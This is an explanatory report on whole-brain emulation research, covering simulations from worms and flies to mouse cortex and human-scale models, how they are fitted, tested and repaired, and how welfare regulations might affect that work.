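*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a dozen earlier very large runs. Three of them, with between 8 million and 58 million neurons, had completely random wiring. A 2009 model of 1.6 billion neurons drew on cat anatomy, and another model had 65 billion.

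Fudan University's model of 86 billion neurons, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), includes more biological detail. The researchers started from MRI scans of one co-author, divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. From a second type of scan, which follows bundles of nerve fibres, they estimated the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The computer then drew individual connections at random using these probabilities. A neuron in the model's cortex receives about 1,000 connections, whereas a real one may have 10,000. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and resets.

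The model ran on 14,012 GPUs and needed between 65 and 119 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, depending on how often its neurons fired. At the slower speed, simulating the five minutes of brain activity reported by Schons would take about ten hours.

The Fudan team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model reproduced fMRI recordings of the same author at rest. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which is a rough sign of activity. The average correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each fMRI reading covers a block of 3.6 million neurons on average. The team did the fitting on a version with only 200 million neurons and found that versions up to 430 times larger produced almost the same signals, so a match with fMRI can't show that the wiring is right.

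The team also tested the model on a task in which the author looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. This time they fitted only the input to the main visual area. The correlation was 0.98 in that area, but averaged 0.53 across the brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the fit to fMRI does little to validate the model. The model also leaves out learning and the time signals take to travel.

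A newer model, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. The team also took connection probabilities from MRI and drew the individual synapses at random. Their software doesn't need to store the synapses, because it can generate the same random ones again whenever a neuron fires. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn. The team ran it in a normal condition and in an epileptic one, where many neurons fired in irregular clusters. They hope researchers will use such models to test treatments for brain disorders.

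The most detailed large model of a mouse cortex dates from November 2025. It has almost ten million neurons in 86 regions and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model was built from the institute's databases of cell types and connections. Each neuron is a branching tree with hundreds of compartments, so the cells are far more realistic than Fudan's. Even so, Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds for each simulated second.

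This model can't learn either. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and has no detailed input from the senses. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire (2025) that a model can run successfully and still be inaccurate or incomplete. The team had to estimate much of the wiring because it had no synapse-by-synapse map of a mouse's cortex.

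### Could a brain with guessed wiring feel anything?

One reason to worry is that nobody knows how accurately a model must copy a brain's wiring to be able to feel. People can feel pain even though no two have the same synapses, so feeling can't depend on one exact set of connections. Perhaps the broad pattern is enough, and the Fudan model copies some of that pattern from a particular human brain. Researchers also deliberately run these models in diseased states, and plan to do so more often. If such a network could suffer, giving it a brain disorder would be an obvious way to cause suffering.

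But development and learning organise the differences between people's brains. A random draw keeps the average number of connections between two regions but loses that organisation. Chalmers's argument for conscious emulations applies only to a copy that preserves the original's causal organisation, so it doesn't cover these models. They also have no body or memories, and it is hard to see where they would get the self-model that Metzinger considers necessary for suffering. Nor do they seem to meet Birch's brainstem test for organoids. The mouse model is only a cortex, and the Fudan model's brainstem is a randomly connected network of about 50 million neurons, with no sign that it produces sleep or waking.

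There is a much stronger case that the models run so far pose no welfare risk. A regulator could reasonably exempt them, or require only that teams publish where their wiring came from. The regulator would need to revisit that decision as the wiring becomes more accurate. The Allen Institute's researchers are already moving from the cortex to the whole mouse brain, and once a mouse connectome exists, they could replace the guessed connections with measured ones.

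### The fitting loop

Researchers find the numbers that a connectome leaves out, such as how quickly a neuron's voltage decays, by trial and error:

1. Guess a value for every unknown number.
2. Run the model with the stimuli that the animal received.
3. Measure how far the model's activity is from the recorded activity.
4. Change the numbers in the direction that should reduce the difference.
5. Run the model again, and repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

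For the third step, a common measure of error is

$E(\theta) = \sum_{i,t} \left( m_i(t;\theta) - r_i(t) \right)^2$

where $\theta$ stands for all the unknown numbers, $m_i(t;\theta)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in the model at time $t$, and $r_i(t)$ is its recorded activity. The fourth step is then

$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla E(\theta_{\text{old}})$

The gradient $\nabla E$ gives, for each unknown number, how much a small increase would raise or lower the error. The step size $\eta$ keeps the changes small. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer modelling software calculates gradients automatically, which allows more powerful fitting.

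The loop can get stuck on a mediocre answer that no small change improves, so teams often start from many different guesses and keep the best results. Some methods also run many slightly different copies side by side. But within one fit, each round's numbers depend on the previous round's results, so a team can't list all its runs in advance.

### A fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, show how much a connectome helps. They modelled the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Without the connectome, they would have had to find more than a million connection strengths. They reduced the unknown numbers to 734 by assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike. The strength of the connection from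 neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$w_{ij} = \pm\, \alpha \, n_{ij}$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses in the connectome, and the sign depends on whether they excite or inhibit. The unknown $\alpha$ is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same for every connection between the same two types. Ten synapses are therefore exactly twice as strong as five. The remaining unknowns are each type's resting voltage and speed of response.

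To fit the model, the team showed it video clips and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small additional network could compute from the model's activity how things in the clips were moving. They fitted 50 versions this way, without using any recordings, and compared the best ten with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

For 32 cell types, scientists already knew whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer. The ten versions together gave the right answer for all 32, and the single best version did so for 30. They also correctly identified the fly's two best-known types of motion detector. But the 50 versions reached similar scores with different settings, so success at the task doesn't prove that a model has the same settings as the fly.

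Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Models that had only the wiring between cell types, not between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. This is further evidence against feeling in the brain-sized test simulations, whose wiring is much cruder. Models with the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, though they were poor at predicting how cells respond to the direction of motion. A model with real wiring may therefore do some of what the brain does before it is fitted to data. If a whole-brain model can feel, a rule that waits for a good fit could start too late.

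### Worm models

BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans*, shows why fitting one neuron at a time isn't enough. A team led by Lei Ma at Peking University published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those involved in sensing and movement, and connects them to a simulated body and surroundings.

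The team worked in two stages, according to an extract from their paper in the Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025). First they built each neuron from data on its shape, ion channels and electrical behaviour, and joined the neurons using the connectome. This made the network's structure accurate, but its activity was not realistic. In the second stage, they ran the whole network and adjusted each connection's strength and whether it excites or inhibits.

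Zanichelli and colleagues say that worm models with bodies now reproduce specific behaviours, but far from everything a worm does. The review *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that such a model could replace some slow experiments on live worms.

More recent work models more of the animal in less detail. In 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* described a model of the worm's somatic nervous system, which is all but the small separate network in its throat. Each neuron is a single compartment whose voltage rises and falls smoothly, as it does in many real worm neurons. The somatic system has 282 of the worm's 302 neurons, so a complete model of it would pass the 90 per cent threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain model.

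### What has to run whole

Researchers can do a lot of fitting on pieces of brain too small to raise a serious welfare concern. The table lists the smallest model that would normally be enough for each kind of unknown.

| What researchers need to find | Smallest model to run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How a neuron responds to input | One neuron | BAAIWorm's first stage |
| Strengths of synapses in a local circuit | The circuit, with suitable input at its edges | The fly's motion detectors, or 230,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex |
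| Strengths of connections between distant regions | Several regions, often the whole brain | The Fudan model |
| Effects of neuromodulators, sleep and waking | Usually the whole brain | Most models still leave these out |

With complete recordings, a team could fit more of the model in pieces. If it had recorded every neuron that sends signals to neuron A, it could feed those signals into a model of A alone, adjust that model until its output was right, and move on to the next neuron. No recording is complete enough for that yet, so the team has to simulate the rest of the brain to generate the missing activity. More recordings from animals could therefore reduce the number of whole-brain runs, although the team would still need some at the end to check that small errors in the pieces don't build up when they are joined.

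Researchers have already begun whole-brain runs for flies. Schons describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that used the exact wiring of all 140,000 neurons. Researchers sent a sugar signal to the model's taste neurons and let activity spread through the connectome. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. They kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response. If a law protected flies, a regulator would have to decide whether a mostly silent brain counts as whole.

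### How much simulated life fitting involves

Suppose a team needs 10,000 runs to fit a model of a whole brain, and each run simulates ten seconds. That adds up to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, of simulated life. Fitting 50 versions, as the fly team did, would raise the total to 58 days.

Those 28 hours consist of 10,000 runs of about ten seconds each. If every run starts from the same state, the model carries nothing over between runs, so it can't remember pain from earlier runs or dread later ones. It might still feel pain within a run, since an animal can feel pain in much less time than that.

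Most of the runs would also be faulty. Activity dies out if the synapses are too weak, and if they are too strong, the neurons drive one another into something like a seizure. These states may involve no experience at all, but nobody could be sure of recognising suffering so far outside the normal range, as Bradley and Saad warn about half-developed human emulations. The later runs resemble the living animal most and have the strongest claim to protection. If only the last tenth come close to normal activity, those runs total less than three hours.

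The stimuli also matter, because a team fitting a model to the zebrafish dataset would subject the model to the startling flashes and futile swimming thousands of times.

For large brains, the computing time required limits the total. At the Fudan model's speeds, 28 simulated hours would take 75 to 138 days on 14,000 GPUs. At the mouse cortex model's speed, they would take 37 days on the whole Fugaku supercomputer. Teams therefore have a strong reason to fit pieces or smaller versions first. Computing time is much less of a limit for a fly.

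### How each kind of rule would affect fitting

A rule at this stage would most sensibly apply to any model that covers the whole brain of a protected species and takes its wiring from a connectome. That would exclude models of single neurons and local circuits, as well as the brain-sized test simulations run so far. It would include every round of whole-brain fitting, even the early ones with random numbers.

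Rules about how to conduct a run would cause little delay. Researchers could fit parts of the model first, keep whole-brain runs short, and use unpleasant stimuli only where no others supply the data. A ban on harmful settings would be harder to follow, because a team often has to run the simulation to learn that its settings cause a seizure. The rule could instead require software to stop a run when activity gets out of control. Most teams would want that anyway, since such a run wastes computer time.

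A team would wait once for a programme licence, and could usually do so while finishing the connectome or fitting single neurons. The licence would have to allow changes to the model's parameters, or the team would need a new one after the first round of fitting. Licensing would be hard to enforce for fly models because the connectomes are public and the computers are cheap. A law might delay laboratories that apply for licences but miss people who run fly models without one, such as those training a simulated fly to play Doom.

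Requiring approval for each run would make whole-brain fitting practically impossible. The team in the example would need 10,000 decisions, and couldn't apply for them together because each round depends on the last. If every decision took the eight weeks that European law allows for an animal project, the approvals would take more than 1,500 years. A regulator who answered within one working day would still add about 40 years, and even an automatic five-minute check would add five weeks. Regulators could avoid most of this delay by counting a complete fit as one run. A team could then apply for all 50 of its fits at once, and would wait about as long as for a programme licence.

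A ban on running whole-brain models would stop this part of the fitting for as long as it lasted, while work on single neurons and circuits continued. It would cause little delay for mice at first, because the mouse connectome isn't ready. For flies, the delay would start almost immediately. Their wiring has already been mapped, and the Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of flies and zebrafish within three to eight years.

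## Running, testing and repairing a whole emulation

A model that fits its data may still behave nothing like the animal in a new situation. To check, researchers connect the model to a body, run the whole system, compare it with the animal, repair what is wrong and run it again. If software can feel at all, it is more likely to feel something at this stage than at any earlier one. The likelihood also rises as the model improves, because improving it means making it more like an animal that may itself feel. Rules that protect emulations would therefore be strictest for the last and most informative tests.

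### What a model has to match

The field has no agreed test for an emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among its main problems. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as activity. They also rate models by how long the models can keep learning, from seconds to years.

The simplest test uses recordings that the team kept back during fitting. With the zebrafish data, for example, a team could fit its model to eight of the nine conditions and then predict the fish's activity in the ninth. The prediction will never be perfect, because an animal's own activity differs each time it meets the same stimulus. That variation gives a natural pass mark. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two recordings of the same animal under the same conditions, $m$ is the model's activity, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of activity, the model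 passes if, on average,

$D(m, r_1) \le D(r_2, r_1)$

This is one way to apply Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, which uses the brain's own noise as the benchmark. Because copies diverge, researchers would have to compare general patterns, such as how often each neuron fires and which neurons fire together, over longer periods.

A model can pass this test for the wrong reasons, so researchers also switch neurons on or off and check that the rest of the network responds as it does in the animal. Then they put the model in a body. Each movement changes what the model senses next, so small errors can build up until it walks in circles or ignores food. Finally, the model has to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to have connections that can change, grow and disappear.

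Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a model's neurons must fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular, because a program can reach food without working anything like a fly.

These tests need very different runs. The lengths below are rough estimates, based on what the same test would involve in an animal.

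| Test | Length of one run | Does the model have to be awake? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity after a brief stimulus | Seconds to minutes | Only if the recorded animal was |
| Response to switching neurons on or off | Seconds | Often not |
| Reflexes and inborn behaviour in a body | Minutes | Yes |
| A memory the animal formed before scanning | Minutes | Yes |
| Learning something new and using it at once | Minutes to hours | Yes |
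| Hunger, sleep and daily rhythms | Days | For much of the time |
| Lasting memory | Days | For much of the time |
| Stability over a lifetime | Weeks to years | For much of the time |

Only the last three need a long run. Checking that a scan has preserved an old memory takes minutes, but checking that the model can form and keep a new one takes days. Long runs are also technically difficult. At the speed of the mouse cortex model on Fugaku, simulating ten days of life would take 320 days.

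### What the fly models have shown

The Berkeley fly model has probably faced the most thorough comparison with living animals. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used it to study feeding and grooming. They checked 164 of its predictions in experiments, and 91 per cent held.

Many of those predictions were easy to get right. In the largest test, the team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and looked for movement of the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model was right about 101 types. But only 14 types caused movement in living flies, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92. Excluding this test, 84 per cent of the predictions were correct. Some predictions led to discoveries, such as the role of one class of taste neurons. Researchers had thought that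 these neurons helped attract flies to salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

Every neuron in the Berkeley model is silent until someone stimulates the network. Activating an inhibitory neuron on its own therefore does nothing, because there is no activity to suppress, and this probably caused some of the model's wrong predictions. The model also has no hunger, neuromodulators or body, and its synapses never change. Its silence without stimulation makes it a weak candidate for feeling anything.

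In March 2026 a start-up gave this model a body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his company, Eon Systems, had created "a real uploaded animal". The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, stimulate matching sensory neurons.
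2. The Berkeley model calculates how activity spreads through the brain.
3. The software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.
4. Ready-made controllers turn these commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The virtual fly finds food by taste, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Vision has little effect on what the fly does, and the team hadn't yet given the body a way to escape threats. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

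Critics objected that the simulated body produced most of the behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that controllers like the body's can turn even random signals into fly-like steps. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon's technical account describes no test of behaviour with that result. The figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, whose model had no body. Eon did useful engineering by showing that a brain model and a body model can work together, but this does not validate the emulation.

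Andregg also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give the fly a rich environment. This is a rare case of a developer adopting a welfare measure unprompted, though the fly probably gains little from a rich environment because it has no hunger and no lasting memory.

The programs that followed the September 2026 map of the male fly had undergone even less testing. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes two. In the Doom program, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and software converts the resulting activity into game controls. In a clip from the Super Mario 64 program, Mario repeatedly flies into a wall. A version that played Pong did not learn (Downes, *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, 2026).

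In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looks at the virtual fly brains whose code he could find and reports that most do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The program in his title, which plays a rhythm game, is overtrained on a single track and hardly uses what the fly sees. Others include so much extra trained software around the connectome that the wiring hardly matters. He says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and for programs like these he is very probably right.

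Still, the Doom program might concern a regulator because, when the player takes damage, it stimulates two dopamine neurons from a group that signals punishment in living flies. Its developer wanted to see whether the model would learn to survive. He didn't need permission to run the training, which he put on a public web page.

### The first fly models that learn

Two papers from autumn 2026 go much further. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 172,433 neurons in all. They used the Berkeley model's settings without fitting them. They first tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known. Seven worked as the team had specified in advance, including the one by which a bitter taste suppresses feeding.

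The team then put 20 virtual flies, each with different starting conditions, into nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. With shuffled wiring, a kind of control that Eon's video lacked, they reached 18 per cent. When the team switched off the senses and replayed the leg commands from successful runs, the flies reached 2 per cent. Two hand-written rules still link the brain to its body, but if the body alone had produced the behaviour, the flies would have done equally well with shuffled wiring.

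Minnick and colleagues also trained the flies to turn away from an odour they had previously approached. When dopamine arrived, certain synapses in the fly's learning centre weakened.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, studied this kind of learning in more detail. The model has no sensors for pain, so Asis delivered punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons while the fly smelled an odour. After 30 pairings, the neurons that promote approach fired 0.3 times a second in response to that odour, down from 11.3. Their response to other odours changed little. The model could then learn to avoid a second odour while keeping most of what it had learned about the first. In another test, with a body, it learned to avoid an odour, unlearned this and learned it again all four times.

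In both models, the researchers wrote the learning rule themselves and applied it to one kind of synapse. Neither model shows learning over days. Each of Asis's basic training trials lasted 0.3 seconds and started with the brain at rest. The synapses kept 74 per cent of their change during a pause in training, but as Asis notes, this only reproduces the decay rate he chose. A test of real forgetting would need a model in which memories fade for the same reasons as in a fly.

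The experiments still involve very little simulated life. One run of 30 pairings, each followed by an unpunished odour, lasts 18 seconds, and the full cycle of learning and unlearning in a body takes about three and a half minutes. But the experiment could use only punishment, because sugar did not activate the neurons that signal reward with the settings Asis used. A rule requiring him to train the fly with rewards instead would have stopped the work until he repaired that pathway.

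### How repair works

When a model fails a test, researchers look for the cause by silencing or stimulating one part at a time until the fault disappears. They then change that part and run the tests again in case the change has broken something else. This takes many runs. To find which neurons a fly needs to respond to sugar, Shiu and colleagues silenced each of 200 neurons at eight strengths of stimulation, a total of 1,600 combinations for one reflex.

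The sense of smell in the two learning flies shows how one repair can lead to another. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the cells in the learning centre. In Minnick and colleagues' model, any odour activated 68 per cent, and almost the same cells each time, so the simulated fly could hardly have told odours apart. The team traced this to neurons that excite one another in a loop, and cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, which brought activity down to near the normal range.

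Asis found a similar fault and attributed it to 44 neurons that communicate partly through electrical connections, which the model can't represent. He made these neurons inhibit others instead of exciting them. Odours no longer looked alike, but only 0.7 per cent of the cells responded, which was too few, so he made the connections to the cells eight times stronger.

Both repairs let a simulated fly learn, but they can't both match how a real fly learns. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested 200 combinations of settings for unmeasured features of the fly's learning centre. The real wiring beat a comparison network in 51 per cent of all combinations, but in 88 per cent of the 95 that let the model learn well. Recordings from living flies point to settings where the model learns badly. Adjusting a model until it behaves properly can therefore move it further from the animal, and the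 team would notice only by checking the model against recordings it hadn't used for the adjustment.

### What a faulty copy might go through

Nobody knows whether these faults would cause pain. They probably don't in fly emulations, but the same kinds of fault would be more worrying in a mouse or human emulation.

*Seizures.* The overactive network of Minnick and colleagues stayed quiet if it started from silence, but a weak input made it fire, and it kept firing after the input stopped. Self-sustaining activity like this across a mammal's whole brain would resemble a seizure. Some human seizures leave people unconscious, while others leave them awake and frightened, so a regulator couldn't assume that an emulation in this state felt nothing.

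In the same model, the signal to jump away from danger reached the right neuron in the brain but not the muscle, because the connectome does not record an electrical connection between them. The team fixed this by adding a connection by hand. A mouse emulation with a similar gap might detect a threat but be unable to move. One without working senses might resemble an animal in total isolation.

An emulation can have the wrong chemistry because software predicts each neuron's transmitter from images and is sometimes wrong. In Minnick and colleagues' model, two large neurons excite the learning centre, although they inhibit it in a living fly. If the same mistake affected the neurons that dampen pain in a mouse emulation, the emulation could be in pain with nothing in its surroundings to cause it. The team might at first notice only that its activity didn't match a living mouse's.

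Before each test in a body, Asis reset the brain, body and position to their starting state and kept only the learned changes. Each such reset would erase part of an emulated person's life. For an animal that makes no plans, a reset may be harmless, and it could even benefit the animal if it ends a bad state.

Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, the imagined human emulation, shows how such things could accumulate. They say it illustrates possible wrongs and does not predict how a typical emulation would be treated. The developers build Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of people. At first her processing is too disordered for beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, probably with sensations and emotions. She becomes coherent after about another million years of trial and error. The developers then test her loyalty,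 erase her memory when she makes the wrong choice, and cause her fear or stress until she stops having unwanted thoughts.

The timescales are far beyond present technology. One stage of Emma's testing runs through about 10 million simulated years in just under two calendar years. At natural speed, that would require more than five million copies running at once. The Fudan team could run one very crude human-sized model at less than a sixtieth of natural speed. Other details are more plausible. The first human emulations will probably combine data from many people, as Schons expects, and a half-repaired emulation could easily pass through something like Emma's confused phase.

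Once Emma is coherent, her developers mostly change her to make her safe and useful. This isn't validation, which makes a copy more like the original. A rule could forbid them to frighten her into obedience without preventing anyone from checking that she sees, moves and remembers normally. Protecting her during the confused phase would be much harder, because developers can find many of the faults that cause the confusion only by running her.

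### From the worm to the human

An emulated worm raises the least concern, because it is doubtful that even a real worm feels anything. Current fly models raise only slightly more concern. They leave out most of what sustains states such as hunger or alertness in a fly's brain, and they run for only seconds or minutes.

A fly model that passed every test would have continuous activity, internal states, and memories of what had harmed it. Under Birch's categories, it would be a sentience candidate, and it would be reasonable to want a justification for punishing it thousands of times. Models are moving quickly in this direction. In March 2026 Andregg's fly model could not form lasting memories, and by November Asis's was learning to avoid two odours.

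Zanichelli and colleagues describe larval zebrafish models that have bodies and swim to keep up with moving surroundings, though most models of the fish cover only particular circuits. An emulation of a whole larva would have an uncertain claim to protection, as the larva itself does, and an emulation of an adult fish would have a stronger one.

With a mouse emulation, welfare becomes a serious concern for almost everyone who thinks software could feel. Few people doubt that mice suffer, and the tests would include hunger, fear and pain. Long tests also start to matter more, because learning shapes more of a mammal's brain than of a fly's. Even a painless test on a human emulation could be wrong if it involved deceiving or confining a person.

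### Ways to avoid full runs

Researchers could do part of the testing without a long run of a complete, awake model. Each substitute leaves something untested.

| Substitute | What researchers can still test | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a brain | Circuits, single senses, many responses to interference | Behaviour that depends on the whole brain |
| A sleep-like or anaesthetised state | Background activity, and whether signals spread correctly | Waking behaviour and most learning |
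| Short runs from a saved state | Reflexes, brief behaviour, memories from before the scan | Lasting memory, daily rhythms, slow faults |
| Stopping at signs of distress | Most ordinary behaviour | Normal responses to pain, fear and illness |
| A simpler species | Methods, software and general rules about neurons | The particular brain the team wants to copy |

Partial brains are the safest substitute for a whole emulation, but leaving out even a small part can greatly change behaviour. When Minnick and colleagues disabled the learning centre, the share of odour sources their flies reached fell from 95 per cent to about 11 per cent, although the rest of the nervous system was still there.

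Deep anaesthesia would be safer than a sleep-like state, because sleeping animals may dream. Researchers could also compare the model with recordings of anaesthetised animals. But they would first need a model that responds to anaesthetics, or moves between sleep and waking, as the animal does. Current whole-brain models leave out most of the chemistry involved.

In practice, short runs would be enough for most tests, because most reflexes and many movements take only seconds. A team could save the model in a calm state, start every test from there, and return to it afterwards. Short runs would miss slow faults, such as synapses that strengthen a little each day until the network becomes unstable.

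Stopping runs at signs of distress has a drawback for science as well as for welfare. If the software ends every run in which a mouse model becomes frantic, the remaining runs will make the model look healthier than it is, so the team should count each stopped run as a failed test. The team also has to recognise distress. It could look for the activity and behaviour of a distressed mouse in a model that works almost normally, but this would not help with a badly faulty one.

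### Which tests a rule would affect

For a mouse, researchers could probably replace most whole-brain tests of single circuits with tests on partial models. They could probably also do many of the remaining activity tests in short runs. A rule that required this would change the order of the work more than its content. As with fitting, researchers would still need some whole-brain runs at the end.

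A rule requiring permission would postpone the tests of behaviour, learning and daily rhythms. These tests have no full substitute, and without them a model would hardly count as a validated emulation. The team might have to repeat them after each repair, so a sensible licence would cover the whole cycle of testing and repair, with limits on the harshest stimuli and the length of each run.

Welfare rules could block some tests altogether, most clearly those involving severe pain, prolonged fear, or deliberately induced brain disorders. How much a rule would block depends on the principle behind it. Under Sandberg's principle, researchers could do to an emulated mouse roughly what they may do to a living one, including some mildly painful learning experiments. A rule against all suffering would forbid those experiments too, so the team would have to rely on rewards. Sandberg's principle would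 be far stricter for a human emulation, since researchers may not frighten or hurt people without their consent.

Blocking the pain tests would not necessarily prevent researchers from building an emulation. An emulated mouse could still match a real one in its senses, movements, memories and sleep. But it would be a poor tool for testing painkillers, and nobody could be sure how accurately it reproduced the mouse's capacity for pain.

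A ban on switching emulations off could be a bigger obstacle than limits on pain. Repair produces a long series of faulty versions, and each could become one of the emulated "patients" that Sandberg warns about. Laboratories could avoid this if the law let them pause a faulty version and store its data, and did not treat an indefinite pause as a death.

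## Whether limits on running would slow the earlier stages

Limits on running brain models could slow scanning and computer-building, even if they aren't aimed at those stages. Researchers use runs to decide what to scan for, so with fewer runs they could know less about what to look for. Some funders pay for brain maps because they hope to see them run, and they might give less if runs were limited. Lawmakers also don't always write narrow laws, so the rules might restrict harmless work in the earlier stages.

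Sandberg and Bostrom examined how the parts of brain emulation research depend on one another, though not with welfare rules in mind. They found few cases in which one capability must be finished before work on another can start. Microscopy and image processing, for example, develop together because progress in either makes the other more useful. But slow progress in one area can still hold back others by reducing demand for their results, cutting their funding and drawing researchers towards work that doesn't lead to emulation. On this account, a ban on running emulations would leave scanning possible but might make fewer people want to do it.

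### Knowing what to scan for

Scanning destroys the brain, so a team has to decide beforehand what to record, based on how much detail the emulation needs. A model of simple spiking neurons needs their connections and firing properties. A more detailed electrical model also needs the types of ion channel in each neuron's membrane, and a chemical model needs the concentrations of substances in different parts of the cell. Electron microscopes show the connections but little of the rest, and recording many kinds of molecule may require several rounds of staining and imaging. The team may have to start again with another brain if it records too little, but it may never be able to afford to scan a whole brain if it tries to record everything.

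Running emulations helps researchers choose what data to collect. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a model's failure can direct them to the measurements most likely to improve the next model. For example, the virtual fly couldn't jump away from danger because its connectome didn't record an electrical connection between two neurons. A team planning a mouse scan might respond by staining for the proteins that form such connections. Nobody yet knows how much these connections, neuromodulators or non-neuronal cells matter across a whole brain, which makes it hard to decide what to collect first.

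A wrong choice could add years to the scanning stage. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the first mouse scan will miss something essential, that earlier runs would have revealed the gap, and that imaging another brain takes five years. Without the runs, scanning would take 15 months longer on average. The one in four figure is invented, and the true delay would probably be shorter, because the team could stain samples from other mice and assume that neurons of the same type contain the same molecules. That would be adequate for a generic mouse emulation, but much less satisfactory for a copy of one particular person, whose brain no longer exists.

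Researchers can also learn a lot about scanning without running a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina as a promising early target, because it is accessible, fairly well understood and not too complex. A team could test whether a scan can reveal what a neuron does by imaging tissue whose workings it already knows and checking the software's answers. But tests on pieces of brain are poor at showing whether an emulation needs the chemicals that govern sleep, hunger and alertness, because these act on much of the brain at once. Researchers are most likely to miss these chemicals, and a ban on whole-brain runs would leave them not knowing whether an emulation needs them.

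How much less researchers would learn under a rule therefore depends on the simplest animal it protects. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, flies and larval zebrafish, find out which details a faithful emulation needs, and only then attempt mammals. A rule that began with the mouse would not affect the work before mammals. If protection began with the fly, researchers could still run emulations of whole worms, but many worm neurons don't fire spikes, unlike most mammalian neurons, so the lessons might not carry over to a mouse.

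### Who pays for brain maps

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that mass markets drive the development of computers, while scientific research drives most progress in microscopy and image processing. They were more worried about work that seemed specific to emulation: handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning large volumes, and automatically identifying cell types, synapses and their properties. Few researchers did this work, and it had weak support. If the only people who still wanted it were those who hoped to run emulations, a ban on running them could remove most of the reason for doing it.

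Much of this work is now funded through projects that don't need anyone to run an emulation. NINDS gives treating brain disorders as one reason for the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, whose first grants support teams with collaborators at more than 40 universities and research institutions. The McGovern Institute's *BRAIN CONNECTS supports research projects aimed at mapping the brain’s connections* (2023) adds the hope of understanding the brain's "neural code", and describes a grant to map long-range connections in the marmoset, a small monkey. The National Science Foundation is paying for Davi Bock's $19 million mapping facility in Vermont, according to *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory* (Flavin, 2026).

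Of the earlier stages, deducing what a neuron does from its image probably has the weakest support outside emulation research. Other biologists would find the results useful, but they can often record from the few neurons that interest them. Someone who wants to emulate a mammal can't record from every neuron in its brain, so they have a much stronger reason to fund the method.

Some projects also depend directly on running a model. The Stanford initiative would have little reason to collect its five years of data if nobody could run the model trained on them. A well-written rule for emulations shouldn't cover running that model, but a cautious donor might not want to rely on the distinction between a simulation and an emulation.

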